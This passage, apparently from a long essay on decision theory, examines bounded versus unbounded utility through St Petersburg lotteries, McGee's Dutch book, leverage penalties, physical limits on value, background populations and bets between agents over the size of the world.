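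If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance is enough to produce a contradiction. It says only that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is also better than that outcome, and that a mixture of lotteries that are all worse is also worse. Suppose a lottery has payoffs of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Pairing the first payoff with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on makes every pair worse than nothing, so the whole lottery must be worse than nothing. But leaving the first payoff on its own and pairing the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on makes every part better than nothing, so the same lottery must also be better than nothing.

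Most critics who want to keep unbounded utility reject dominance for infinite mixtures. Some keep stochastic dominance, which says that one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. This condition compares only the final probabilities, so it treats the lottery in the first proof as equal to itself, however the prizes are grouped. Others allow only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano answers that a realistic agent should give some probability to facing a St Petersburg game, and that excluding such lotteries gives up the spirit of unbounded utility.

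He considers bounded utility the easiest solution. For people committed to unbounded utility, he suggested the more drastic step of no longer representing uncertainty with probabilities. He later became more sympathetic to rejecting dominance.

### Should ever larger universes dominate?

Christiano thinks ordinary reasoning about the universe already leads to this problem. Perhaps there is a 5% chance that civilisation could last far longer by using almost no energy, which might allow 10^100 times as many happy lives as we would otherwise expect. There might be a 1% chance that the resources civilisation gathers early give exponential returns, and a 20% chance that the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. Each possibility seems to outweigh the ordinary case, and combinations of them seem to outweigh any one alone.

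Each comparison supports a different policy. Exponential returns favour settling space quickly, while other possibilities make avoiding extinction more important than speed. Someone can make any of these considerations appear to dominate by matching universes in different ways. Christiano concludes that decisions should not rest on this kind of argument.

One critic replied that many of the larger universes contain regions that don't matter to our choices because we can't affect them. The critic added that errors accumulate in a civilisation that reuses its energy, and that known physics makes the probabilities drop sharply at some point. The critic was unsure how to handle such hypotheses, but thought the worst of them might turn out to be meaningless, which would make bounding utility unnecessary.

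This is a fair reply to some of Christiano's examples, but it depends on the probabilities falling faster than the stakes rise. Christiano tentatively prefers to give up the idea that larger universes matter in proportion to their size. He would use the real probability of each universe, and within each universe he would still value a flourishing population almost in proportion to its size. In the formula u = R^γ · f(r/R), this means that the size exponent γ is near 0 and f is almost linear.

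### A ceiling in every world is not a bound

If f takes values only between 0 and 1, utility in a world of known size R can never exceed R^γ. An agent with γ = 1/2 therefore has a ceiling of 10 in a world of 100 units and 1,000 in a world of a million. This ceiling rises without limit as worlds get larger, so the agent's utility is bounded in every world of known size but unbounded overall.

Even an agent that gets everything it wants from 1% of any world has this problem if its size exponent γ is positive. The shape of f within a world doesn't prevent it, because the infinite sum comes from R^γ. Avoiding the problem requires utility to stay below one fixed number across worlds of all sizes, which the bounds on f guarantee when γ = 0.

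Value under average utilitarianism does not grow with population, but it is not always bounded. MacAskill has pointed out that if a single being's welfare could grow in proportion to the resources it received, giving that being everything would make average welfare grow in proportion to total resources.

An agent with γ = 1 could bound its utility by treating every world larger than some size B as worth only B. In the example where the world has a 1% chance of containing 1,000,000 units instead of 1, the weight of the large world then depends on B.

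| Ceiling B | Weight of the large world |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 or more, or no ceiling | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |

Any ceiling on utility makes expected utility finite, but in this example only a ceiling below a million reduces the weight of the large world. Kosonen similarly warns that even with bounded utility, tiny probabilities of enormous value can decide a choice if the ceiling is very high.

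### McGee's bets

The philosopher Vann McGee argued in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999) that an agent with unbounded utility can accept a series of good bets and be certain to lose. A Dutch book is a set of bets with this property. In one version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and offers these bets, with payoffs in utility:

| Bet | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first heads is on flip 1 | 3 if it is on flip 2 |
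| 2 | 4 if the first heads is on flip 2 | 9 if it is on flip 3 |
| 3 | 10 if the first heads is on flip 3 | 21 if it is on flip 4 |

The series of bets continues without end, with each loss one more than the previous gain and each gain one more than twice the loss in the same bet. The first bet has an expected utility of −1/2 + 3/4 = 1/4, the second 1/8, and so on, so the agent accepts them all. But the agent ends up one unit worse off whenever the first heads comes. If it comes on flip 3, for example, the agent gains 9 from the second bet and loses 10 on the third.

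If the agent stopped after any finite number of bets, it would still have a chance of a large gain. After ten bets, it loses 1 unit with a probability of 1,023/1,024 and gains 3,069 with a probability of 1/2,048, so its expected utility is about 0.5. Adding more bets makes this prize larger and less likely, and in the infinite series the chance of winning it is zero.

The online essay *Trust in Bayes* stresses that the argument only requires outcomes with arbitrarily high utility. Utility doesn't have to be linear in anything, and no outcome has to be infinitely good. A bounded utility function blocks the series because the required gains would eventually exceed the bound.

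The argument requires infinitely many bets, which nobody can make. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay defending bounded utility, quotes McGee's answer that it would be surprising if rationality worked only because we face finitely many choices. This gives the argument some theoretical interest, but people with unbounded utility can reasonably reply that it doesn't show a mistake in any choice they will ever face.

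A commenter on the essay compares the bets to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …. Grouping the terms one way gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, and grouping them another way gives −1 − 1 − 1 − …. Mathematicians accept that some series have no sum rather than conclude that there is a largest integer. The comparison shows that bounding utility is not the only possible response, but an agent still needs a way to choose when its expected utilities have no sum.

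### Unbounded utility with a finite expectation

Another commenter on the essay observes that most of these problems disappear if an agent's beliefs make extreme outcomes improbable enough. Suppose each planet in the universe adds one unit of utility, and the probability of exactly n planets is 1/2^n. Utility is unbounded, but its expected value is 2. The agent would not believe anyone who offered McGee's later bets. The prize in the tenth bet has to be 3,069 planets, won with a probability of 1/2,048, but the agent thinks the probability that at least that many planets exist is 1/2^3,068.

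For an agent uncertain about the size of its world, the same solution is a tail with α above γ. Whether this is reasonable depends on where the probabilities come from. One proposal in the theory of inductive reasoning gives each hypothesis a probability that falls with the length of its shortest description. But a short description can specify a very large number. "Ten to the power of ten to the power of a hundred" takes only a few words, so this rule gives it a probability far larger than one divided by the number. Of the utility functions that a computer could calculate, apparently only the bounded ones have finite expectations under such a rule.

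### Penalties on large influence

Some people have therefore suggested a special penalty for hypotheses on which one decision has enormous effects. The standard example of the problem is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $5 and threatens to make a vast number of people suffer if you refuse. The stranger can make that number as large as they like, so an agent with unbounded utility might always pay.

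A "leverage penalty" divides the probability of being able to affect N people by N, because if one person's decision affects N others, very few people in that world are in the decisive position. The product of the penalty and the number affected is then the same for every N, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

Christiano objects that this penalty doesn't address uncertainty about the size of the universe. If a universe could hold N people whose fates depend on one decision, it could also hold N people in ordinary situations who reason alike and make the same choices. When they all choose the same sandwich, the combined effect is also enormous, even though none of them has special influence, so larger universes would still seem to matter more.

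It is also hard to say what evidence could overcome the penalty. Astronomy might give us reason to think that 10^100 future people depend on what happens in this century. A factor of 1/10^100 would make this almost impossible to believe, but a milder penalty might not be enough to justify refusing the stranger. One defender of unbounded utility guesses that a proper account of how observers locate themselves in the universe might make huge payoffs improbable without any artificial penalty.

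### The price of a bound

Bounding utility has its own implausible consequences. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes someone who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years, but the chance of getting them is less than one in 10²¹.

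Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory is reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, an arbitrarily small chance of some sufficiently large payoff is better than any sure thing. On a timid theory, a tiny reduction in the probability of a payoff is sometimes not worth accepting, however much larger the payoff becomes. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Expected value theory is reckless if value is unbounded and timid if it is bounded.

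Suppose y years of happy life have a value of y/(y + 1,000), which never reaches 1. An agent with this utility function accepts the first six trades, giving it a 99.4% chance of a million years. It refuses the seventh, which offers ten million years for a further 0.1% reduction in probability. It would refuse even if the devil offered a trillion trillion years, because a million years already have a value above 0.999.

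An agent whose utility is within ε of a bound of 1 refuses any gamble with more than an ε chance of leaving it with nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to accept for bad outcomes, since each additional year of suffering doesn't seem less bad than the one before. A bounded utility function can also make a choice depend on what already exists in distant places.

These problems must be weighed against those of recklessness. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against sacrificing sure goods for tiny chances cannot be upheld in every case. Kosonen describes the debate as inconclusive because plausible principles support recklessness, but some of them conflict with one another when outcomes can be arbitrarily good. One alternative is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but Kosonen notes that this also violates plausible principles.

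### Where the bound would lie

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues for bounded utility more from introspection than from McGee's proof. When its author imagines better and better utopias, each further improvement seems to matter less, as if the value were approaching a maximum. The author places this maximum far, but not wildly, above what humanity can hope for, even in a future with benevolent superintelligent AI.

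A commenter sees a dilemma in bounding utility. A bound low enough to affect real choices looks like a failure to care about large numbers, while an agent with an extremely high bound behaves in practice as if it had none. The commenter also imagines an agent that cares less and less about each new thing as it nears its maximum, until it cares about nothing. This worry is weaker than it sounds, because an agent near its maximum may still have a lot of utility to lose.

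MacAskill argues that people who accept an upper limit on value do so because of common-sense intuition, and that this intuition would place the limit very low on a cosmic scale. He thinks a civilisation that had achieved a common-sense utopia within the solar system would already be more than halfway from zero to the limit. On that view, people in such a utopia should refuse to stake it on an even chance of filling 20 billion galaxies with equally good lives.

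Someone replied to MacAskill that whether value has a limit matters less than how high the limit is, because value could eventually level off and still leave room for futures many orders of magnitude better than the present. MacAskill agreed that this is possible in principle, but thought it unlikely if common sense is the reason for believing in a limit.

He also mentioned that the axioms of expected utility theory require bounded utility when they are extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. This argument gives no particular reason to think the bound is low, because the axioms require only that one exist.

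A high bound on utility might still lead to fairly ordinary behaviour. Christiano suggests that if some enormous but finite payoff is possible, the best way to pursue it is probably to stay sane, keep options open and learn more about the situation. An agent that can wait and learn would then have less urgent need to know where the bound lies, but this would not help an agent that must accept or refuse a single irreversible gamble now.

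## Where the simple model leaks, and what that does to the effects

The model so far assumes that an agent can find gambles to take, knows what physics allows, can affect everything it cares about, and is certain of its own utility function. Here, a "leak" is any way that something the model fixes or leaves out changes the decision. Some leaks make an agent less eager to gamble, some give tail scenarios more weight, and some do both.

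### Nobody to gamble with

A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* agreed that convex utility makes an agent seek risk, but thought the agent's behaviour would be messy in practice, partly because a lottery usually requires someone else to play it with.

An agent can't win more than its betting partners can stake. Suppose an agent with utility r² holds 10 units in a world of 100. If others will stake all 90 of their units, the agent can take a one-in-ten chance of holding all 100, for an expected utility of 1,000. If its only willing partner has 5 units, the best fair gamble is a two-thirds chance of holding 15, for an expected utility of 150. With no partner, it keeps its 10 units, for a utility of 100.

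A shortage of partners reduces how much the agent gambles but can make it accept worse odds. An agent with access to fair gambles values resources linearly until it takes those gambles, so it turns down unfair ones. Without a partner, it can still take risks that don't need anyone's agreement, such as theft. With 10 units, it would attempt a theft that gave it a 2% chance of ending up with all 100 units and a 98% chance of losing everything, because the attempt has an expected utility of 200.

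### An uncertain cap

The commenter also suggested that convex agents might act as though resources were bounded, because they care about a bounded measure, such as a share, or because they think it sufficiently probable that the universe is literally bounded.

A bounded measure does have this effect, but a high probability of a bounded universe may not. Take an agent with utility r² that starts with 1 unit. Its world holds 1 unit with probability 0.99 and 1,000,000 units with probability 0.01. If the agent can't gamble, its utility is 1 in either world, so the large world supplies 1% of its expected utility. Now suppose it will learn the size of the world and can then take any fair gamble. In the large world, it can stake its unit on a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000 units, which has an expected utility of 1,000,000. The large world then supplies 99.99% of the agent's overall expected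 utility, despite having a probability of only 1%.

An uncertain cap can also keep an agent gambling when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent that controls all of a known total can only lose by gambling. But suppose an agent controls all 100 units it knows about, and an expedition has a 2% chance of leaving it with 10,000 units and a 98% chance of leaving it with nothing. If its utility is r², staying home gives it a utility of 10,000 and the expedition gives it an expected utility of 2,000,000, so it chooses the expedition.

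### Research as a reason for caution

The commenter also suggested that new physics might open up vastly more resources. A convex agent might then do best to secure enough research capacity to make such a discovery, perhaps a few galaxies' worth, and not gamble beyond that.

Suppose a breakthrough would give the agent a trillion galaxies, and an agent with r galaxies has a chance of r/(r + 1) in a million of achieving it. With utility r², the breakthrough is worth 10²⁴, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs anything the agent could do with its present galaxies. Five galaxies give the agent 83% of the highest possible chance. A coin toss between no galaxies and 1,000 gives it only 50% of that chance on average, so it prefers the certain five. If no breakthrough were possible, it would much prefer the coin toss, which would have an expected utility of 500,000, compared with 25 for the five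 galaxies.

An observer might call this agent risk-averse. In fact, it protects its present resources because it cares so much about an extremely unlikely prize.

The result depends on research having diminishing returns. The commenter noted that competition for the new resources would complicate the result. If a rival with 100 galaxies always makes the discovery before any smaller agent, five galaxies are useless, and the coin toss for 1,000 becomes the better choice again.

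The commenter's list ended with infinite ethics, the problem of comparing outcomes that contain infinite value. If infinite resources might be available, expected utility may not rank the agent's options at all.

### How much value physics allows

Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that no decision can affect an infinite amount of value unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. Because nothing travels faster than light, we can reach only a finite region. Finite matter in a finite region can store only a finite amount of information, so it has only finitely many distinguishable arrangements. If value depends on the physical world, or on what physical brains can conceive, there is a limit to how much of it a decision can create or destroy.

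If it grew at 2% a year, the world economy would be about 10^860 times its present size after 100,000 years. Light takes about that long to cross the Milky Way, so by then people could not have settled anything beyond our galaxy and its surroundings. That region has a mass of about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms, of which only 6.5% is ordinary matter.

Sandberg and Manheim generously suppose that someone immediately turns all of this mass into people, which makes 4 × 10⁴⁰ people at 70 kilograms each. If each produced $1 million a year for 100,000 years, they would produce $4 × 10⁵¹. Relative to the present value of all human production, which the paper puts at $50 quadrillion, that is a return of only 0.08% a year. (Dividing $100 trillion a year by their 2% discount rate actually gives $5 quadrillion, but the correction barely changes the return.) Even if each person produced $10¹⁰⁰ a year, the return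 would be about 0.3%.

Over longer periods, the volume that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. This limits the earlier results about compound growth, because the histories that dominate expected utility in those results require resources to keep multiplying. But the limit is still many billions of galaxies, which is large enough that a tail scenario could outweigh everything else.

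### Things that seem infinitely better

Some people consider certain things infinitely better than others. They might hold that no number of bananas is worth a human life. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent this ranking if the world can hold only finitely many bananas.

Suppose there can be at most 10 lives, 10 bananas and 10 blueberries. Someone who puts lives above bananas and bananas above blueberries can give a blueberry the value 1, a banana 11 and a life 121. Ten bananas and ten blueberries are then worth 120, less than one life. The paper's formula would value a life at M² + 1, where M is the maximum number of each good. That gives 101 here, which is too low because it is less than 120, but (M + 1)² works.

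These numbers reproduce choices between guaranteed outcomes but not between gambles. A person who thinks a life infinitely better than a banana would prefer any chance of saving a life, however small, to ten bananas. The values above imply that they would take the bananas if the chance were below about 91%. Representing their preferences with finite numbers therefore requires setting a lowest probability that they take seriously.

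Sandberg and Manheim defend such a limit with the example of Robert, who prefers a 10^−100 chance of $100 billion to $1 for certain. If he won, his bank statement, the newspapers and everyone he knows might together give him evidence with odds of 10⁵⁰ to 1, still far too weak to overcome his initial doubt. They find it absurd for him to choose an outcome he could never believe had happened.

This argument assumes that people should care only about outcomes they could confirm, but someone can reasonably buy life insurance that they will never see pay out. The proposed limit also would not exclude any of the tail scenarios considered so far. It excludes only probabilities below about one in e^(10^123), a number based on how many quantum states the visible universe could have.

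### If the physics is wrong

Sandberg and Manheim accept that current physics might be mistaken, but they doubt that a correction would allow infinite value. New theories usually refine old ones instead of discarding them, and both relativity and quantum mechanics placed stricter limits on what can happen than classical physics did. They still think it reasonable to assign a very small probability to laws that allow infinities.

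For someone who maximises expected value, even a very small probability of infinite value brings the problem back, since any fraction of infinity is infinite. Sandberg and Manheim reply that common arguments for risk-neutrality don't apply here. A person might choose a 60% chance of $200 over a certain $100 because they expect many similar choices, and their gains and losses will average out. The laws of physics are settled only once, so there is nothing to average. But accepting this reply means giving up risk-neutrality about value, so the physical limits have not solved the problem by themselves. The reply also won't persuade someone who is risk-neutral for another reason, such as thinking that every additional happy life is equally good.

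The physics could also be wrong in a way that allows more resources, but still a finite amount. If we add to the two-world example a one-in-a-billion chance that new physics makes 10¹⁵ units available, this possibility receives 99% of the weight in the decision with a size exponent of 1, and 0.3% with an exponent of 1/2. A physical limit therefore reduces the influence of larger worlds only if the agent's doubt about the limit is small relative to the stakes it would expect if the limit were wrong.

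### Resources that already serve the agent's values

An agent might care about resources that its choice does not affect. Suppose that B units elsewhere already go to its values, and that its utility depends on the total, B + r. For an agent with u = (B + r)², absolute risk aversion is

−u″/u′ = −1/(B + r)

This is negative, so the agent is still risk-seeking, but it approaches zero as B grows. With u = 2^(B+r), the same calculation gives −ln 2, or about −0.69, whatever B is. The background multiplies every utility by 2^B, which doesn't affect the agent's choices.

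The table shows which certain amount the agent considers as good as an even chance of 0 or 100 units.

| Utility of the total | B = 0 | B = 1,000 | B = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 25 | 49.4 | 49.999 |
| Logarithm | 0 | 48.8 | 49.999 |
| Square | 70.7 | 51.2 | 50.001 |
| 2 to the power of the total | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The first three agents become nearly risk-neutral because a gamble over 100 units barely changes a total of a million, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. They would still disagree about a gamble over a million units.

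This flattening also changes how much the large world matters in the two-world example. Without any background resources, an agent with utility √r gives the large world 91% of the weight, and one with logarithmic utility gives it 1%. With a billion background units, both agents would gain almost a million times as much from controlling all of the large world as from controlling all of the small one, so both give the large world 99.99% of the weight. For an agent with utility r², the weight falls from 99.99999999% to 99.99%. Background resources thus make all three agents behave as though their size exponent were close to 1.

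*All About Concave and Convex Agents* mentions a more exotic background, in which an agent has counterparts in other universes and cares about how much they all control. If 1,000 counterparts face the same choice and their coins land independently, their average holdings will be close to 50 units whether or not they gamble. An agent whose utility is the square of that average would value the coin toss at only 50.02 certain units, instead of 70.7. But if the counterparts all win or lose together, the agent is as risk-seeking as before.

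### The Egyptology objection

It seems odd for a decision to depend on what exists in places it cannot affect. Derek Parfit raised this objection to average utilitarianism, which implies that someone deciding whether to have a child would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. If they were happy enough, a new life could lower the average. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection and also raise it against bounded utility.

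Suppose a total of y years of happy life has a utility of y/(y + 1,000), and an agent can either add 1,000 years for certain or take a 60% chance of adding 2,500. If no other lives count, the certain option has an expected utility of 0.5 and the gamble 0.43. If 10,000 happy years already exist elsewhere, the certain option has an expected utility of 0.917 and the gamble 0.919, so the agent should gamble. Because the right choice depends on how much happy life exists elsewhere, the agent would have to learn about ancient history or distant galaxies before deciding.

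Some utility functions with a ceiling avoid this problem. If the utility of y years is 1 − e^(−y/1,000), existing years multiply every difference in utility by the same number, so they don't change the ranking. But this function falls without limit as outcomes get worse. As with customary wealth, only linear and exponential functions give rankings that never depend on the background, and none of these has both a floor and a ceiling when value can be arbitrarily good or bad.

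Someone could instead apply the bound only to the difference each choice makes. Distant lives would then no longer affect the result, but the result would depend on what counts as a single choice. Two separate choices that each add 1,000 years would have a combined utility of 1, while one choice that adds 2,000 years would have a utility of 0.67.

### Average utilitarianism with a large background

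Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas accept this kind of dependence in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. They show that many views on which the value of a world isn't a sum over individuals come to agree with some additive view if enough people exist whom the choice doesn't affect.

Their illustration starts with 10 billion people who have a welfare of 1. One option raises everyone's welfare to 2, and another creates some number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. If no one else exists, an average utilitarian prefers to help the existing people, no matter how many new people the other option would create. Now suppose the second option creates a trillion people, and there is also a background population of 20 billion people with a welfare of 1 whom neither option affects. Helping the 10 billion gives an average of 1.33, while creating the trillion gives 1.49. Creating the trillion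 gives the higher average whenever the background population exceeds about 10.4 billion.

Tarsney and Thomas think the real background population is at least substantially larger than the present human population. It may include past people, animals and life on other planets, and the Earth has trillions of vertebrates at any one time. But a large background doesn't always lead an average utilitarian to favour larger populations. If the background's average welfare were 1.6, an average utilitarian would count each new person with a welfare of 1.5 as a loss.

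Similar results hold for other views. Variable-value views converge to the same critical-level view as average utilitarianism. Some views that combine total or average welfare with a penalty for inequality converge to prioritarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare but gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. One exception is a view that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. When the background population is large, this view often ranks a tiny benefit for someone badly off above an astronomical benefit for someone only slightly better off.

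For an agent that cares about averages or shares, a large background can bring back the pull of large worlds. Take the earlier case in which every unit supports one person, with welfare 1 only if the agent controls it, and add Z people with welfare 0 whom the agent can't affect. Average welfare is then

r/(Z + R) = (r/R) · R/(Z + R)

The agent's share is now multiplied by R/(Z + R). While R is much smaller than Z, this factor grows almost in proportion to the size of the world, as it would with a size exponent of 1. The next table applies this factor to the two-world example.

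| Background people | Weight of the large world |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.98% |

The factor never exceeds 1, so the extra weight on larger worlds levels off once the reachable world is much larger than the background. With 1,000 background people, even an infinite world would count only 1,001 times as much as the small world. The effect also requires the background to stay the same size as the reachable world grows. If larger reachable worlds come with proportionally larger backgrounds, R/(Z + R) is the same in both and the large world's weight stays at 1%.

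### Uncertainty about the background

Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the background can settle many choices without any assumption about attitudes to risk. He relies only on stochastic dominance, which compares options by their chances of reaching each level of value.

An agent with utility r² would prefer a 40% chance of 100 units of value to a certain 50, since the gamble has an expected utility of 4,000 against 2,500. Neither option dominates the other, because the certain option gives a better chance of reaching 50 units and the gamble gives a better chance of reaching 100.

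Now suppose the agent cares about the total value in the universe and is very unsure how much exists elsewhere. Let the chance that this background value is more than x units above its midpoint be ½e^(−x/200), with the same chance of being more than x units below it. The chance that the total ends up at least 100 units above that midpoint is then 38.9% with the certain option and 38.2% with the gamble. For at least 1,000 units, the chances are 0.433% and 0.424%. The certain option gives a higher chance of reaching any given total, so anyone who prefers more total value to less should choose it, even if they would otherwise be risk-seeking.

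The number 200 sets how widely the background might vary. If it were below about 123, the certain option would no longer dominate. It also wouldn't dominate if the background followed a bell curve of any width, because the gamble would always give a better chance of reaching high enough totals.

With a background this uncertain, even an agent with utility 2^r has no expected-utility reason to gamble, because both options give it infinite expected utility. A known background, by contrast, never makes this agent less risk-seeking.

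Background uncertainty has to be much greater before stochastic dominance requires an agent to pursue tiny chances of enormous prizes. With the same kind of distribution, a one-in-a-million chance of a prize dominates one unit for certain only if the background varies on a scale of at least about a million units, however large the prize is. With less uncertainty, an agent can refuse the gamble without violating stochastic dominance. The principle therefore supports following expected value more readily in ordinary gambles than in gambles on tail scenarios. Someone unsure how much value the whole universe contains might still be uncertain enough for it to support expected value in both.

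### Uncertainty about which utility function is right

An agent might also be unsure how much the size of the world should matter. Suppose it gives equal credence to a share-based view, u = r/R, and a size-scaled view, u = r. To average their utilities, it has to decide how the two scales compare, because multiplying all of one view's utilities by ten doesn't change how that view ranks options but makes it count ten times as much in the average.

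In the two-world example, the agent could calibrate the views so that controlling all of the small world has a value of 1 under both. Controlling all of the large world then also has a value of 1 under the share-based view, but 1,000,000 under the size-scaled view. Averaged across the two views, the large world counts about 500,000 times as much as the small one.

It could instead calibrate the views to agree on the value of controlling the large world. Control of the small world is then worth 1 on the share-based view and a millionth on the size-scaled view, which averages to about half. Control of the large world is worth 1 on both views, so it counts only about twice as much.

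Another option is to have both views assign the same expected value to full control of whichever world turns out to be real. The table includes the probabilities of the two worlds.

| What the views agree on | Value of the large world relative to the small one | Weight of the large world |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the small world | about 500,000 | 99.98% |
| Control of the large world | about 2 | 2% |
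| Expected value of full control | about 101 | 50% |

This is a version of the two-envelope problem, in which one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. Whichever envelope you hold, the other seems equally likely to contain twice as much or half as much, so swapping seems to gain 25% on average. But the same reasoning would also favor swapping back. The mistake is to use the amount in your envelope as a fixed unit, when that amount differs between the two cases.

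The same choice of scaling affects attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent has equal credence in f(s) = √s and f(s) = s², and can have half of a known world for certain or an even chance of all or nothing. If both functions are scaled so that controlling everything is worth 1, the certain half is worth 0.48 and the gamble 0.5. If they are instead scaled to give controlling 1% the same value, the gamble is worth about twice as much as the certain half, because s² then assigns far larger values to large shares than √s does.

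### Dai and Christiano on larger universes

*Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Dai, 2018) suggests that a total utilitarian might care much more about influencing universes with vastly more resources than about using the resources in ours. In the discussion that followed, Dai argued that even on many versions of total utilitarianism with an upper limit on value, controlling larger universes could still be several orders of magnitude more valuable.

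Paul Christiano replied that Dai was mishandling a two-envelope problem. He thought that someone who gives 10% probability to a view on which the two kinds of universe matter equally shouldn't conclude that the larger ones matter 100 times as much. This is correct if the views assign the same value to the larger universe, because the smaller one is then worth at least a tenth as much on average, so the ratio can't exceed 10. But if the views assign the same value to the smaller universe, the ratio has no upper limit.

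Dai responded with a thought experiment in which our universe is equally likely to support 10^120 computer operations or 10^(10^120). He suggested that many total utilitarians would be at least 100 times happier to learn that the larger number was right. He pictured his moral uncertainty as a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its plausibility, and thought more than 80% of the members who cared about wasted cosmic resources would agree. Christiano put the figure at 50% or 60% and said members who cared about our own universe would stop the others from dominating.

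Christiano also mentioned a ratio of only 5, and Dai did not see where it came from. Calibrating on the larger universe, so that every member values it at 1, would explain the ratio. If 80% of the members value the larger universe 100 times as much as the smaller one and 20% value both equally, the smaller one is worth about 0.21 on average, which gives a ratio of 4.8. If the calibration uses the smaller universe instead, the same members give a ratio of about 80. Much of their disagreement seems to be about which universe to calibrate on, not about how plausible each view is.

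Calibrating on the small world has some appeal, because people form their moral views by thinking about outcomes of familiar size. But it lets the size-scaled view dominate even at low credence: an agent with only 1% credence in that view would still count the large world about 10,000 times as much as the small one. Calibrating on the large world has the opposite fault. As Moorhouse and MacAskill object, the size-scaled view would lose influence whenever astronomers found that the universe was larger than they had thought.

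The agent could avoid a common scale by letting the views bargain. Sandberg and Manheim favour this approach for infinite value, since a parliament based on bargaining is designed to keep any single theory from dominating the decision. The result depends on what each view would get if bargaining failed, so the agent has to choose that fallback instead of a unit of value. Christiano thought that trade with other agents would matter more than one's own valuation, because market prices would then determine what resources in each universe were worth.

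The table lists the direction in which each leak pushes the two effects.

| Leak | Risk-seeking | Pull of tail scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No partner to gamble with | Fewer gambles, but the agent accepts worse odds | Weaker if the agent needs gambles to gain much of a large world |
| Uncertain cap on resources | Stronger, if more might be found | Stronger |
| Possible new physics | Weaker while research has diminishing returns | Stronger |
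| Physical limits | Weaker near the limit | Weaker only if the agent has little doubt about the physics |
| Known resources elsewhere that serve the agent's values | Weaker, except with exponential utility | Stronger with concave utility, weaker with convex power utility |
| Fixed background population, for an average utilitarian | No change when utility is linear in the share | Stronger until the world outgrows the background |
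| Very uncertain background | Weaker in ordinary gambles | Mostly left open |
| Uncertainty between utility functions | Depends on calibration | Depends on calibration |

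## Bets and bargains over the size of the world

Agents that disagree about how much large worlds matter can both gain from a size bet, even if they agree on every probability. In such a bet, one party gets more if the world proves large and the other gets more if it proves small.

Two agents each own half of a world that holds 1 unit of resources with probability 0.99 and 1,000,000 units with probability 0.01. The first has linear utility, u = r. The second has u = r/(r + 1), which stays below 1 and is already 0.999 at 1,000 units. They agree that the second agent will take the whole world if it is small but keep only 1,000 units if it is large.

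| Agent | Units if small | Units if large | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, before the bet | 0.5 | 500,000 | about 5,000 |
| Linear, after the bet | 0 | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| r/(r + 1), before the bet | 0.5 | 500,000 | 0.34 |
| r/(r + 1), after the bet | 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

The second agent gives up 499,000 units in the large world, which would have added only 0.001 to its utility there. In exchange, it gets an extra half unit in the small world, which adds 0.17, and the small world is 99 times as likely.

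Many other terms would suit both agents. The linear agent would give up its half of the small world for anything over 49.5 extra units in the large one. The second agent would give up its entire claim on the large world for about 0.023 extra units in the small one. Expected utility theory doesn't determine which terms they settle on between these extremes.

When the world has more than two possible sizes and both agents value shares linearly, an efficient deal gives the agent with the higher size exponent every world above some cutoff and the other agent every world below it. This is because an agent with size exponent γ values a share of a world of size R in proportion to p(R) · R^γ, so an agent with a higher exponent cares relatively more about larger worlds. Suppose the chance of a world larger than x is x^(−1.5), and that a share-based agent and a linear agent each start with half of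 every world. If they set the cutoff at 2 units, the share-based agent's expected share rises from 50% to 65%, and the linear agent's share of its value-weighted probability rises from 50% to 71%.

An agent with logarithmic utility and a share-based agent with a linear f would have nothing to gain from such a deal if each owned half of every world, because both weight world sizes by their ordinary probabilities.

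### Tastes and beliefs

A size bet can look like a disagreement about the facts. In the two-world example, a linear agent would accept the same bets as a share-based agent who was 99.99% confident that the large world was real.

Some economists distrust bets that depend on conflicting beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two mathematically identical trades. Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, and they swap. Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they bet their dollars on it. Nobody has a reason to talk Alice out of the swap, since she can't be wrong about which fruit she likes. But Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil,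 and no single probability would make the bet attractive to both of them.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test for calling a trade an improvement. Everyone it affects must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must also be a single belief under which they would all prefer it. They don't have to actually share that belief. In another of their examples, an inventor thinks her company has a 90% chance of success, and an investor who puts the chance at 30% pays the start-up costs in return for half the profit. The deal passes because both would still want it if they both believed 90%.

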